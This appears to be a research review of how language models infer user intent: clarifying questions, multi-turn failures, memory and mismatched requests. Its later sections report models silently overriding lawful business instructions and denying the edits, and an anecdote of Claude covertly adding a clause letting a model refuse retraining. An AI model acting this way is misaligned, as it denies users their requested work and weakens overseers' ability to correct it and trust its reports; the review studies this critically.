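2. The software hides between 1 and 15 of the details, favoring important ones, and a model rewrites the rest as a natural request.
3. The assistant asks questions. A simulated user who has the full description answers them without volunteering anything else.
4. The assistant writes the description from which an image generator would work.
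5. A judge model applies the checks for the hidden details. The reward is the share of them that the new description satisfies.

The researchers ran 32 episodes for each request and made the choices in above-average episodes more likely. An easily guessed detail appears in nearly every episode, so it hardly affects the comparison. The episodes differ in how well the questions worked.

This reward is closely related to the value of information. The value of each question is measured from the expected result that the previous one reached, so the values of successive questions add up to the final result minus the result without asking. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered 14.8 percent of hidden details if it asked nothing and 27.7 percent if it asked one question per hidden detail, so its questions added about 13 points. After training, the figures were 13.6 and 78.2 percent, so the questions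 added about 65 points. Training made the model much better at asking, since its score without questions did not improve.

#### The study with people

The preregistered study had 76 participants and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to 15. Everyone used the trained and the untrained model three times each, in random order. The table gives averages per session. The similarity rows show how much closer the description and the image came to the originals through the conversation, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

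| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model roughly doubled both gains while asking fewer questions and taking less time. Its questions were about 21 words longer after statistical adjustment, and people's answers were longer too. The advantage was clear after three to five answers but not after one or none, which suggests that it came from the conversation itself. The researchers slightly relaxed their preregistered exclusion rule on session length, but this affected three participants and is unlikely to explain the result.

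The practical benefit is harder to judge. The gains in similarity are small in absolute terms, and nobody asked participants whether they were happier with the images. The baseline was also an 8-billion-parameter model not trained with the method, so the comparison doesn't show that the method would improve a leading model that already asks good questions.

The study also gives much stronger evidence on how to ask than on when to ask. In training, the model asked exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, so it never had to learn when to stop. In simulations where it could choose when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details. With human participants, the assistant kept asking until the participant wanted to stop.

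### What asking costs

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the burden of asking a question, which the value formula leaves out. It gives every question a penalty of 1, plus up to 1 more if the question is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is not worth asking, for example because the user has already given the answer or the agent could look it up.

Two annotators tested this measure on pairs of customer-service conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75 percent of the time. A score based only on whether the questions were worth asking matched their judgments almost as often (73.6 percent), while the number of words in the questions matched only 56.7 percent. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones, which is reassuring about the longer questions in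 the image study. But the annotators were only reading transcripts, and a customer waiting for a refund might be less tolerant of both.

Eight models asked 2.84 questions per conversation on average when they had no limit. Zhang and colleagues then capped the number:

| Limit | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of the benefit from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
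| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on how much users mind being asked. If full success at the task scores 100 points, a three-question limit suits users who would give up more than about 2 points to avoid one unit of burden from being asked, and everyone else is better off without it.

The right limit on questions also depends on the model. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A strict limit would sacrifice little performance with GPT-4.1 but a good deal with GPT-6 Astra.

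Asking too little can be the larger problem even when there is no limit on questions. In the shopping tasks, each simulated customer had about seven requirements that the opening request left out, and agents that could ask as many questions as they wanted found out only 31.1 percent of them.

Under the same limits, having the agent check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said reduced the burden of asking by another 13 percent, with little loss of success. Without the record, the same review removed good and bad questions alike.

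### Simulated users and people

Most of these results come from simulated users, which researchers can question millions of times but which don't behave like people. Tang and colleagues measured the difference by having 19 people play the user in 79 planning sessions. When the agent proposed a plan that wouldn't work, people rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it in 43 percent of their replies. An ordinary simulated user did this in only 7 percent of replies. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters compared with the simulated user's 35.

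This changed the results. The agent's first plan was unworkable more often with the simulated user (48.5 percent of sessions) than with people (32.9 percent), but after revisions it was unworkable slightly less often with the simulated user (6.1 percent) than with people (7.6 percent). A developer who tested only with the simulated user would underestimate how well the agent asks and overestimate how well it recovers from a rejected plan. When Tang and colleagues built a simulated user from the human sessions, it withheld the correcting fact in 48 percent of such replies, close to the human rate.

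Whether a method seems to help can depend on how readily the simulated user volunteers information. Zhang and colleagues tested their review method with GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question. It raised task success by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when users followed the benchmarks' original instructions. The researchers note that nobody knows which behavior is more realistic.

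A simulated user can follow its instructions and still behave differently from a real one. Human reviewers found no violations in 97 of 100 conversations with the simulated user in *MultiVerse*, a much better result than in some earlier benchmarks. But it is instructed to be reticent and to answer direct questions accurately, and a busy person might do neither.

Simulated users differ most clearly from real ones in patience. Pranav M R and colleagues gave some of their simulated users limited patience, and these answered on average about two-thirds of the questions the assistant was allowed to ask. Real participants answered a median of three of a possible 15. They also stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough, and the simulation did not account for this. Training with impatient simulated users didn't help either, since the resulting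 model recovered fewer details from them than the model trained with patient ones (65.9 against 69.1 percent).

Even so, the questions that the model learned from patient simulated users worked better with people who soon stopped answering. This is the best evidence so far that an unrealistic simulated user can still be useful for training. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout the task, just as the people in Tang and colleagues' sessions had notes listing the missing facts. A user who has not yet decided what they want would have nothing similar to consult and could not answer many of these questions.

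## How a model follows an intent that emerges or changes

A user who can't answer a clarifying question at the start may still supply the missing details later, often after seeing a first reply. Other users begin with a clear intent and then change it. Either way, the model has to infer the user's current intent from messages written at different times, usually after it has already written replies based on an earlier version of that intent.

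### One task told in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split benchmark tasks that give all the information at once into several messages. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is preparing to fight his sister, then give his hourly rate, his target and the melting rate.

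A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces of the request and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and rephrasing it in its own words. Software scores each full answer the tested model gives. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The tested model therefore gets several attempts, but it isn't told at the start that more details are coming.

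The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task: code, database queries, calls to software tools, mathematics, descriptions of data and summaries. Every model did worse when the task came in pieces, even over just two turns. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39 percent, while its introduction describes a fall in the average score from 90 to 65 percent, a relative drop of 28 percent. The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations* reports that accuracy fell from about 90 to 51 percent. Errors by the simulated user or the scoring software are unlikely to explain any of these drops, because a manual check of several hundred conversations found errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2 percent.

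#### How an early answer persists

Before the last message, the model has been told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so the obvious answer is 3 hours. The last message adds that 8 melt every hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that recalculates from the start will get this right. A model that adjusts its earlier answer might add 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in 3 hours, for a total of 4.2. This wrong answer, which is an illustration and not from the experiment, is too low because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

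Laban and colleagues found that models failed because they wrote too much, offered final solutions too early, filled in missing details with wrong assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts. According to PromptHub's *Why LLMs fail in multi-turn conversations and how to fix it*, final answers to coding tasks grew from about 700 characters to more than 1,400 because new details rarely made a model discard its earlier guesses. Models that waited longer before answering did better. Those that answered early and wrongly eventually received the same details, so missing information can't explain their lower scores.

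#### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran the same task many times and separated loss of aptitude from loss of reliability. Aptitude is the score in a model's best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. In an invented example, a model scores between 85 and 95 when it gets a task all at once, and between 35 and 85 when the task comes in pieces. Its aptitude falls by 10 points, while its unreliability rises from 10 to 50.

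In conversation, the 15 models lost a little aptitude and became much less reliable. On single messages, the more able models also tended to be more reliable, but in conversation all of them were very unreliable. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore get better results by starting a new one and putting everything in the first message.

### Two explanations for the drop

Laban and colleagues describe the failure as unreliability, in which a model goes wrong and does not recover. Liu and colleagues accept the measurements but argue that the models can still do the tasks and have misread what the user wants. They consider an early guess rational for a model whose training rewarded helpful answers and often penalized evasive ones. The simulated user's next message then adds another fact without saying that the answer was wrong, which the model may take as a sign that the user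 accepted it. In their formula, the probability of inferring the right intent falls while the ability to carry it out stays much the same.

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap. They argue that a model can't recover details the user left out, and that strong and weak models lost nearly the same share of their performance in Laban and colleagues' data. They put this loss at about 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the original 39 percent unless 60 percent is the share of performance that remained.

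#### The mediator

Their remedy, the mediator between user and assistant, works in four steps:

1. The researchers find tasks that a model failed when the details came in pieces but solved when it had the full instruction.
2. A language model called the Refiner compares each failed conversation with the full instruction and writes down general lessons. One is that a user who has not explicitly approved the previous solution is not satisfied with it.
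3. The mediator, also a language model, reads a new conversation together with these lessons and rewrites it as one complete instruction.
4. The assistant answers the rewritten instruction.

The method requires no further training of the model. Liu and colleagues tested it on models including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and report that it recovered a substantial part of the lost performance.

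This success fits both explanations. The assistant gets a clear statement of the intent, which Liu and colleagues say it lacked. It also works from that statement instead of the conversation, so its input no longer includes its own wrong attempts, which Laban and colleagues blame.

The experiment is also weaker evidence that the mediator can adapt to individual users, which is the larger aim. Liu and colleagues want the mediator to learn each person's habits from conversations in which that person rephrased a request until it worked. But they tested it with the benchmark's simulated user, whose main habit is to add facts without comment, and they used the benchmark's full instructions as the successful wording. Real users may never write instructions that complete.

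### What a better model could do about missing details

Before the user mentions melting, no model can work out that Jay needs 5 hours, but it doesn't have to commit to 3. It can ask whether anything else affects the total, or answer "3 hours if none of them melt", which states the assumption that might be wrong so that the user can correct it. Developers can train models to do both, and the experiments on clarifying questions show how much models can improve at asking.

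The argument from missing information also doesn't apply to the end of these conversations. If the model hasn't already succeeded, the simulated user continues until it has revealed every piece of the instruction, so the model has the same facts for its last reply as it would have had from the full instruction. The model may still be unsure what the user's silence about earlier answers means, but the Refiner's lesson about this is a general rule that developers could teach the assistant directly.

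Liu and colleagues attribute the constant relative loss to the similar data and methods that developers use. The loss is evidence about what that training produces in models of different sizes, but it is weak evidence about other training, which might still help.

Sometimes an agent can find the missing detail by searching the web. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) tested agents on requests for recommendations in which a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as the temporary closure of a museum that would normally be on any itinerary for its city. The agents easily found such events when asked about them directly, but when the request didn't mention the event, their scores were as much as 27.5 points lower, even at high reasoning effort. In more than half of the failures, the agent had not searched directly to check whether the relevant fact had changed.

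#### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The drop is measured against performance when the same pieces of a task are listed in a single message, so rewording the task to split it up can't explain the loss.

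Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class one of these findings, that models have difficulty putting a task together from instructions spread over several turns, as weakened, because the effect is smaller but still present. Two related problems, missing facts in the middle of long texts and abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them, have largely disappeared. Progress has been slow, but it suggests that better models can help at least somewhat.

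### When users change their minds

In the snowball task, each message adds to the ones before it, but people also revise and withdraw what they have said. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, extended the method to such conversations, including some in which the user switches to a different goal partway through. They found that performance dropped substantially in several model families.

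In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) investigated whether outdated parts of a conversation cause the harm. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, treats an intent as a list of requirements that the user can add to, delete from or edit. A user might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another, or set a condition and later drop it. The researchers included a dropped condition only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model that still follows it scores lower.

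Researchers converted 627 tasks into conversations at three levels of difficulty and tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on them. The easiest conversations contained about 1.6 replaced or withdrawn items on average, and the hardest about 4.7. The mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384, but the change varied widely between tasks. The score fell from 0.582 to 0.273 on one set of coding problems, barely changed on summaries, and rose slightly on calls to software tools.

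The researchers then compared eight models on 125 tasks. When a single message gave the final version of each task, the models got full marks on 58 to 64 percent of the tasks. When they had to work it out from the hardest conversations, they got full marks on 18 to 26 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59 to 18 percent. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the current gap may be smaller.

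The hardest conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns compared with 13 for the easiest. To test whether length caused the lower scores, Zhang and colleagues gave the final task in the first turn and followed it with neutral turns that left it unchanged. The score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for changing conversations with the same number of turns. Length therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the loss.

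#### Supplying the right answer about intent

If models fail only because they misread the current intent, telling them the intent should solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty:

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The final task in a single message | 0.778 |
| The conversation and a correct list of current requirements | 0.549 |
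| The conversation and StateForge's list of current requirements | 0.467 |
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |

The correct list closed less than half of the gap. Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that the rest of the conversation makes no difference once the intent is fixed, but here the rest of the conversation seems to have made a large difference. This favors Laban and colleagues' explanation, in which old material continues to mislead the model. The test is imperfect because the model still had to recognize that the list overruled the earlier messages.

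StateForge, the researchers' own remedy, uses a separate model to update the list of requirements after each message. It removes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. If someone plans a trip by car and then decides to take the train, it should remove the parking arrangements too. Two existing tools that shorten the conversation without removing outdated requirements in this way scored 0.354 and 0.392, about the same as using no tool. A summary can preserve both the old choice and the new one, leaving the model to choose between them.

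The careful bookkeeping may not explain the improvement, though. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between StateForge and simple recaps that used as many model calls and as much text.

Users may also help by recapping what they want. In 100 simulated delivery, shop and travel tasks, an agent's partial-credit score was 0.103 lower when the intent changed during the conversation than when the agent received the final intent directly. The gap disappeared when the simulated user restated the whole intent at the end. But the agent fully completed the same share of tasks with and without the restatement, so the evidence for this sensible advice is modest.

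Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model on examples of a stronger model using its written reasoning to keep track of changes. The trained model's score on changing conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without a mediator or separate list, while its score on single messages fell from 0.745 to 0.718. It had no more information about its users than before, so this is the most direct evidence that training alone can recover some of the performance models lose in conversation.

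Models can fail in ways other than following outdated instructions. In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues inspected, agents often correctly left out a requirement that the user had deleted. In calls to software tools, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong field. For example, if a user moved a dinner from six to eight o'clock, the agent might book a table for eight people.

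### Remembering a user across conversations

Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. In principle, this is the best remedy for missing information. Suppose someone types "How do I get rid of mint?" and the assistant remembers that they have a laptop running Linux Mint. If the memory raises the probability that they mean the operating system from 0.3 to 0.9, leaving 0.08 for the plant and 0.02 for the flavor, the uncertainty falls from about 1.3 bits to about 0.5 without the assistant having to ask. But if the person has since sold the laptop, the memory makes the assistant more confident in the wrong reading.

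Even within one conversation, it is hard for a model to make good use of evidence about a person. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* tested Google's Gemma 2 models, now more than two years old, as assistants that had to infer a user's taste in flights over a series of interactions. Their recommendations were poor compared with those of an ideal statistical model and didn't improve with more evidence.

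#### Changes that users state

A model can fail to follow a stated change if the user mentions the old preference again. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,200 short dialogues in which users replace one choice with another. In half of them, the user later adds that they are still thinking about the old choice while comparing options. When the user changed their choice only once, models gave the new choice 73 percent of the time without this remark and 21 percent with it.

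The scoring counts every return to the old choice as an error. That is harsh, since a person who remarks that they are still thinking about the old choice may be having second thoughts, and a good assistant might ask about them. The remark also changes several things at once, including how often the old choice appears and how close it is to the question, so the experiment can't show which of these changes caused the models to return to it.

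#### Changes that users only imply

People often don't announce that a preference has changed. Someone who once asked for quick ways to cycle to the office may later mention a broken leg. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) reports a study of how nine models handled changing preferences, using 27,720 test items. The models were almost always right when users said outright that a preference had changed. When an event implied the change, they were right 2.2 to 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for people given the same questions. These figures are less reliable than those from the studies above because a language model wrote the account, which doesn't identify the nine models or give a sample item.

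Scores this far below chance mean that the models consistently chose the old preference, since a model that had no idea what the event meant would guess and sometimes be right. The models hadn't simply lost track of a long text, and more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Some worked out in their written reasoning what the event meant for the user, but were no more likely than the others to act on it.

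Presenting the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 points. Part of the original failure may therefore come from how models treat test questions, where the safest choice is usually whatever the text says explicitly. But in the conversational version, the models began to override preferences that users had stated outright.

#### Preferences that don't apply

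An assistant's memory of a user can be accurate but irrelevant to the current request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants often bring irrelevant memories into a conversation, which interferes with understanding what the user wants now. Suppose an assistant remembers that a gardener refuses to use weedkiller. It should use this fact when the gardener asks how to clear their own herb bed, but ignore it when they ask for a summary of how commercial farms control weeds.

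*PairPref* (2026) pairs each user preference with one situation that calls for using it and another that calls for setting it aside. A reply scores 1 if it relies on the preference openly, 0.5 if it does so implicitly and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the average scores in the two kinds of situation measures how well a model tells them apart. This difference is zero for a model that openly relies on the preference in every reply, and also for one that never uses it.

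## When the request and the user's goal differ

A model may understand a request perfectly and still have to choose between what the user asked for and what would help them. For example, a gardener might ask for a weedkiller that lingers in the soil, which could ruin the lettuces they plant next month. The model can err by following the request even though it won't help, or by overriding it with its own judgment of what is best. Researchers have mostly tested for these errors separately, and a change that makes one rarer may make the other more common.

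### Answering a mistaken question

Programmers call one common version of this mismatch the XY problem. A person wants to achieve X, assumes that method Y will do it, and asks only about Y. In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI released *XYBench*, a benchmark of 8,115 such questions. In one example, someone asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but it is sliding because the cupcakes are still warm. Recommending cornstarch would answer the question but wouldn't stop the frosting from sliding.

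The benchmark has 1,557 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, 184 from its sister sites and 102 that the researchers collected by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the other 6,272, more than three-quarters of the total, from wikiHow guides. PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a summary of the paper on a Korean developer forum, says that a Stack Overflow question qualified if an answer or comment mentioned the XY problem. Claude then worked out the stated request and the underlying goal from the accepted answer and the three highest-scoring ones, and GPT-5 helped remove questions for which a direct answer would do. People who checked samples of the labels found them all correct for 84 percent of the Stack Overflow questions but only 68.5 percent of the wikiHow ones, so the Stack Overflow results are more reliable.

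Five models wrote one reply to each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the replies on three measures, and two people independently checked 500 of its judgments:

| Measure | What the judge decides | Agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Whether the reply offers a solution to the stated request, and whether it offers one to the underlying goal | 97.5–100% |
| Misconception | Whether the reply steers the user toward the goal and discourages or avoids the mistaken approach | 84.6–93.3% |
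| Emphasis | Whether the reply focuses on the stated request, on the goal, or on both about equally | 74.2–79.8% |

On Stack Overflow questions, 59 to 71 percent of the models' replies offered a solution to the user's underlying goal, but only 35 to 41 percent made it the main point. The top human answers offered such a solution 67 percent of the time and made it the main point 55 percent of the time. The pattern is clearest in GPT-5, which offered a solution to the goal slightly more often than people did (71 percent) but made it the main point much less often (41 percent).

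This comparison uses the emphasis measure, where the judge and the reviewers agreed least. Random errors by the judge would probably shrink a gap of 14 points, but a consistent error, such as a tendency to misread long replies that list many options, could create one. The reviewers checked only replies from models, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show how well it classifies human answers. The human answers also had an advantage, because Claude had derived the underlying goals from answers like these.

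The 55 percent figure also isn't necessarily a standard that people should meet. Many people who vote on an old Stack Overflow answer found it by searching for the question as written, and some of them may have had a good reason to use method Y.

### Recognizing the better answer

In another test, models given two finished answers picked the one aimed at the underlying goal 71 to 84 percent of the time, according to PyTorchKR. The researchers take this as evidence that models can recognize the more helpful answer but don't write it themselves.

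The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A model choosing at random between two answers would pick the one focused on the goal half the time, while a written reply can also balance the goal and the request. If the balanced replies are excluded, Ai2's ranges imply that between 38 and 47 percent of the rest focused on the goal, still far below 71 percent. But choosing between two answers was also easier than it looks, because GPT-5 had already made a similar choice when it filtered the questions, and any model with similar judgment would tend to agree with it.

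Choosing is also easier than writing because someone else has already thought of the goal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because well over half of the models' own replies included a solution to the goal, though they often gave it too little weight.

When the researchers added a line to the prompt asking the model to correct any misunderstanding, the share of Stack Overflow replies that identified the misconception rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. The emphasis hardly changed, though, because the models added a warning but still built the reply around the question as asked. Their training may encourage this by rewarding them for meeting stated requirements but not for questioning them.

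Sometimes a model misses the goal altogether. In the "car wash problem", someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. They need to drive because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested six models and found that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. Their analysis of individual tokens suggests that the models reacted to keywords more than they combined the facts. This failure differs from the one in XYBench, where models usually knew of a better solution, and a reminder to correct misunderstandings might help less here.

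### Goals that the user left out

A user can also ask for the right thing but omit some of what they want. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay their rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from their checking account, which leaves them with overdraft fees. The paper formally defines a stated goal as misaligned with the user's true goals if some sequence of actions would achieve everything the user stated without achieving everything they wanted.

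The researchers tested this on planning puzzles from five domains, such as stacking blocks or routing delivery drivers. In each puzzle, a simulated person had several goals. The model received only some of these goals, along with the plan the person expected it to follow, which contained clues to the rest. In one example, the model was told that block 5 should end up on block 1, but not that the person also wanted block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip. The model scored a point only if it listed every goal and added no others.

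No model asked a question without being told to. That isn't surprising, because the prompt told the models to name the goals. In a second experiment, the models first wrote questions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which knew the goals, answered them. The table shows the share of puzzles that two of the models got completely right, with the same wording for the final prompt in both experiments:

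| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, with questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Averaged over the five domains, asking questions raised Gemma's score from 18 to 24 percent and lowered Qwen's from 29 to 24 percent. The large gain in Blocksworld may be partly because the simulated person sometimes listed every goal, so the model had nothing left to infer. At other times the simulated person gave false information, such as claiming that the problem file's list of goals was complete.

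The losses arose because asking questions, though it helped the models find missing goals, also led them to credit the person with goals the person didn't have. The share of Gemma's answers with at least one extra goal rose from 17 to 33 percent, and Qwen's from 11 to 36 percent. These are mid-sized models working on artificial puzzles, and *MultiVerse* found that stronger agents gained a great deal from consulting the user. But an assistant that acted on an invented goal would make the opposite error from the one XYBench measures.

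### Changing the request without saying so

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models silently override clear, lawful requests from business users. A reply counts as a silent override if it weakens or alters the user's instructions without flagging the change. By AlShikh's standard, a model should either write what the user requested or clearly separate any suggested changes from the main draft. The test has 145 prompts from 12 areas of business, including requests to draft payment terms that the parties have already negotiated, write a personnel policy and update a company's internal software. Fifteen models responded to each prompt once.

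| Model | Prompts with a silent override |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than Claude, pooled | 5.8% |

Some runs produced no complete result and are counted as prompts without an override. Excluding them raises the figures to 46.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35.8 percent for Fable 5.2. The difference between the Claude models and the rest is much too large to be due to chance.

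The gap between the Claude models and the others was largest in sensitive areas. The two Claude models together overrode 70.8 percent of legal prompts, compared with 19.9 percent for the other models. In the "Deep HR" category, the figures were 66.7 and 5.1 percent, and healthcare operations and financial management were similar. If the 12 areas had about equal numbers of prompts, each of these Claude figures comes from only about 25 replies. The Claude rate in the remaining eight areas would then be around 20 percent, still well above the other models' rate.

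AlShikh has a commercial interest in the result, having co-founded Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses and competes with Anthropic for the kind of customer the prompts imitate. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) reports that Writer launched its own flagship model in August 2026. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a test's author decides which prompts to include and what counts as weakening an instruction, and both decisions affect the results. For example, if a user asks for a contract clause with a fixed late fee and the model adds "to the extent permitted by law", readers could disagree about whether this is a silent change or ordinary legal drafting. The other models' highest reported rate was also in the legal category, perhaps because the two are harder to tell apart there.

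#### What the model says about its changes

AlShikh also challenged the Claude models on 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. In 75.4 percent of these cases the model admitted to substituting its own judgment, and in 20 percent it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The denials are a problem because a user who asks directly should get a true answer. The admissions are weak evidence of why the changes happened, since a model under repeated pressure may accept an accusation to satisfy the user and may have no reliable access to the cause.

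*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes how Lundqvist used Claude Opus 5.5 to help train another model on invented documents, to give that model certain beliefs about itself. One was that it should accept correction and retraining "even in extreme cases". In the instructions for generating the documents, Claude added an exception without saying so: a model could decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The method had worked for other beliefs, but the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many of the documents it had seen. When Lundqvist pressed for an explanation, Claude admitted adding the exception, said the notes recorded no reason for it, and suggested that it had most likely copied a common formula.

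The evidence is a single story, which Lundqvist calls "highly anecdotal", but it shows why this error is worse when the model doesn't mention it. If Claude had pointed out the exception, Lundqvist could have deleted it in a minute. Instead, the experiment appeared to show that the method didn't work. And if the clause was a habitual phrase, the model may sometimes override a request silently without forming a view about what is best for the user.

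Models can object to an instruction openly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on 100 prompts that pressed them to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, completed the task while openly objecting to the instruction in 17 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 more often rejected the instruction and withheld the content (16 percent, against 8 percent for Opus). The other four models almost never did either. Disputing instructions is therefore a different tendency from silently changing them, and developers could in principle train away the second while keeping the first.

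### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against both errors, as in its example of the programmer who would like to hear about a second bug but may not want it fixed. AlShikh's rule about keeping suggestions separate from the draft is similar. In both cases, the model should use its understanding of the goal to decide what to mention, and let the user decide what to change. If AlShikh's figures are roughly right, the Claude models often failed to meet Anthropic's standard.

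*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that built the application, then those of the user. This complicates the user's right to decide. Suppose a law firm instructs its chatbot to add a standard disclaimer to every contract. An employee who asks for a contract without the disclaimer will still get one that includes it, and may not be able to see the firm's instruction. To the employee, the model will seem to have silently overridden the request, although it was obeying the firm. The model could avoid this misunderstanding by mentioning that it had added the disclaimer, unless the firm had told it not to.

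Giving a model written standards doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers that discuss the persistent instructions developers give to models, and found contradictory claims about how far these instructions can control a model's behavior. Some studies report fewer unsafe outputs when the instructions state values explicitly, while others find that models don't reliably act on those values or resolve conflicts between them as intended.

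### Four replies to one request

Suppose the gardener writes, "Write a note asking my neighbor to spray the mint bed with the long-lasting weedkiller on Saturday. I'm planting lettuces there next month." The model could respond in four ways:

1. It complies and writes the note.
2. It complies and flags the problem. It writes the note, then adds underneath that the weedkiller may still be in the soil when the lettuces go in, and that digging up the roots would avoid this.
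3. It asks, "That weedkiller could harm the lettuces. Do you still want to use it?"
4. It silently alters the request. It writes a note asking the neighbor to dig up the mint, and introduces it with "Here's your note."

The gardener has probably overlooked the danger to the lettuces, but may have a reason for the plan that the request leaves out. For example, they might be planting the lettuces in boxes of fresh soil. Let m be the probability that they have overlooked it. A suitable note is worth 1 and an unsuitable one 0, and asking costs 0.1 in delay, as before. Suppose also that reading the warning costs every user 0.02, and that 90 percent of the users who need it act on it. The average values are then

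- 1 − m for complying,
- (1 − m) + 0.9m − 0.02 for complying and flagging,
- 0.9 for asking,
- m for silently altering the request.

| Reply | Value if m = 0.7 | Value if m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Comply and flag | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Ask | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Silently alter | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With these invented numbers, silently altering the request is better than flagging the problem only when m is above 0.89. Even then, the model would do better to change the note and say so, because a gardener with fresh soil could ask for the original back. The calculation also understates the possible harm of a silent change. It treats a wrong note as merely useless, but the neighbor may spend Saturday digging before anyone notices.

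Flagging the problem can fail too, because the user may not read the warning in time. If the assistant sends the note to the neighbor itself, a warning afterwards may come too late, so asking first is safer.

#### Which test would catch which reply

Applying the definitions in XYBench and AlShikh's study to these replies gives nearly opposite results:

| Reply | XYBench's measures | AlShikh's standard |
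|---|---|---|
| Comply | An error: no solution to the underlying goal | Acceptable |
| Comply and flag | Credit for the solution, but probably not for emphasis | Acceptable |
| Ask | Little credit, since each model gets one reply and this one contains no solution | Not a silent override, though the note is missing |
| Silently alter | Full credit: focuses on the goal and avoids the mistaken approach | An error |

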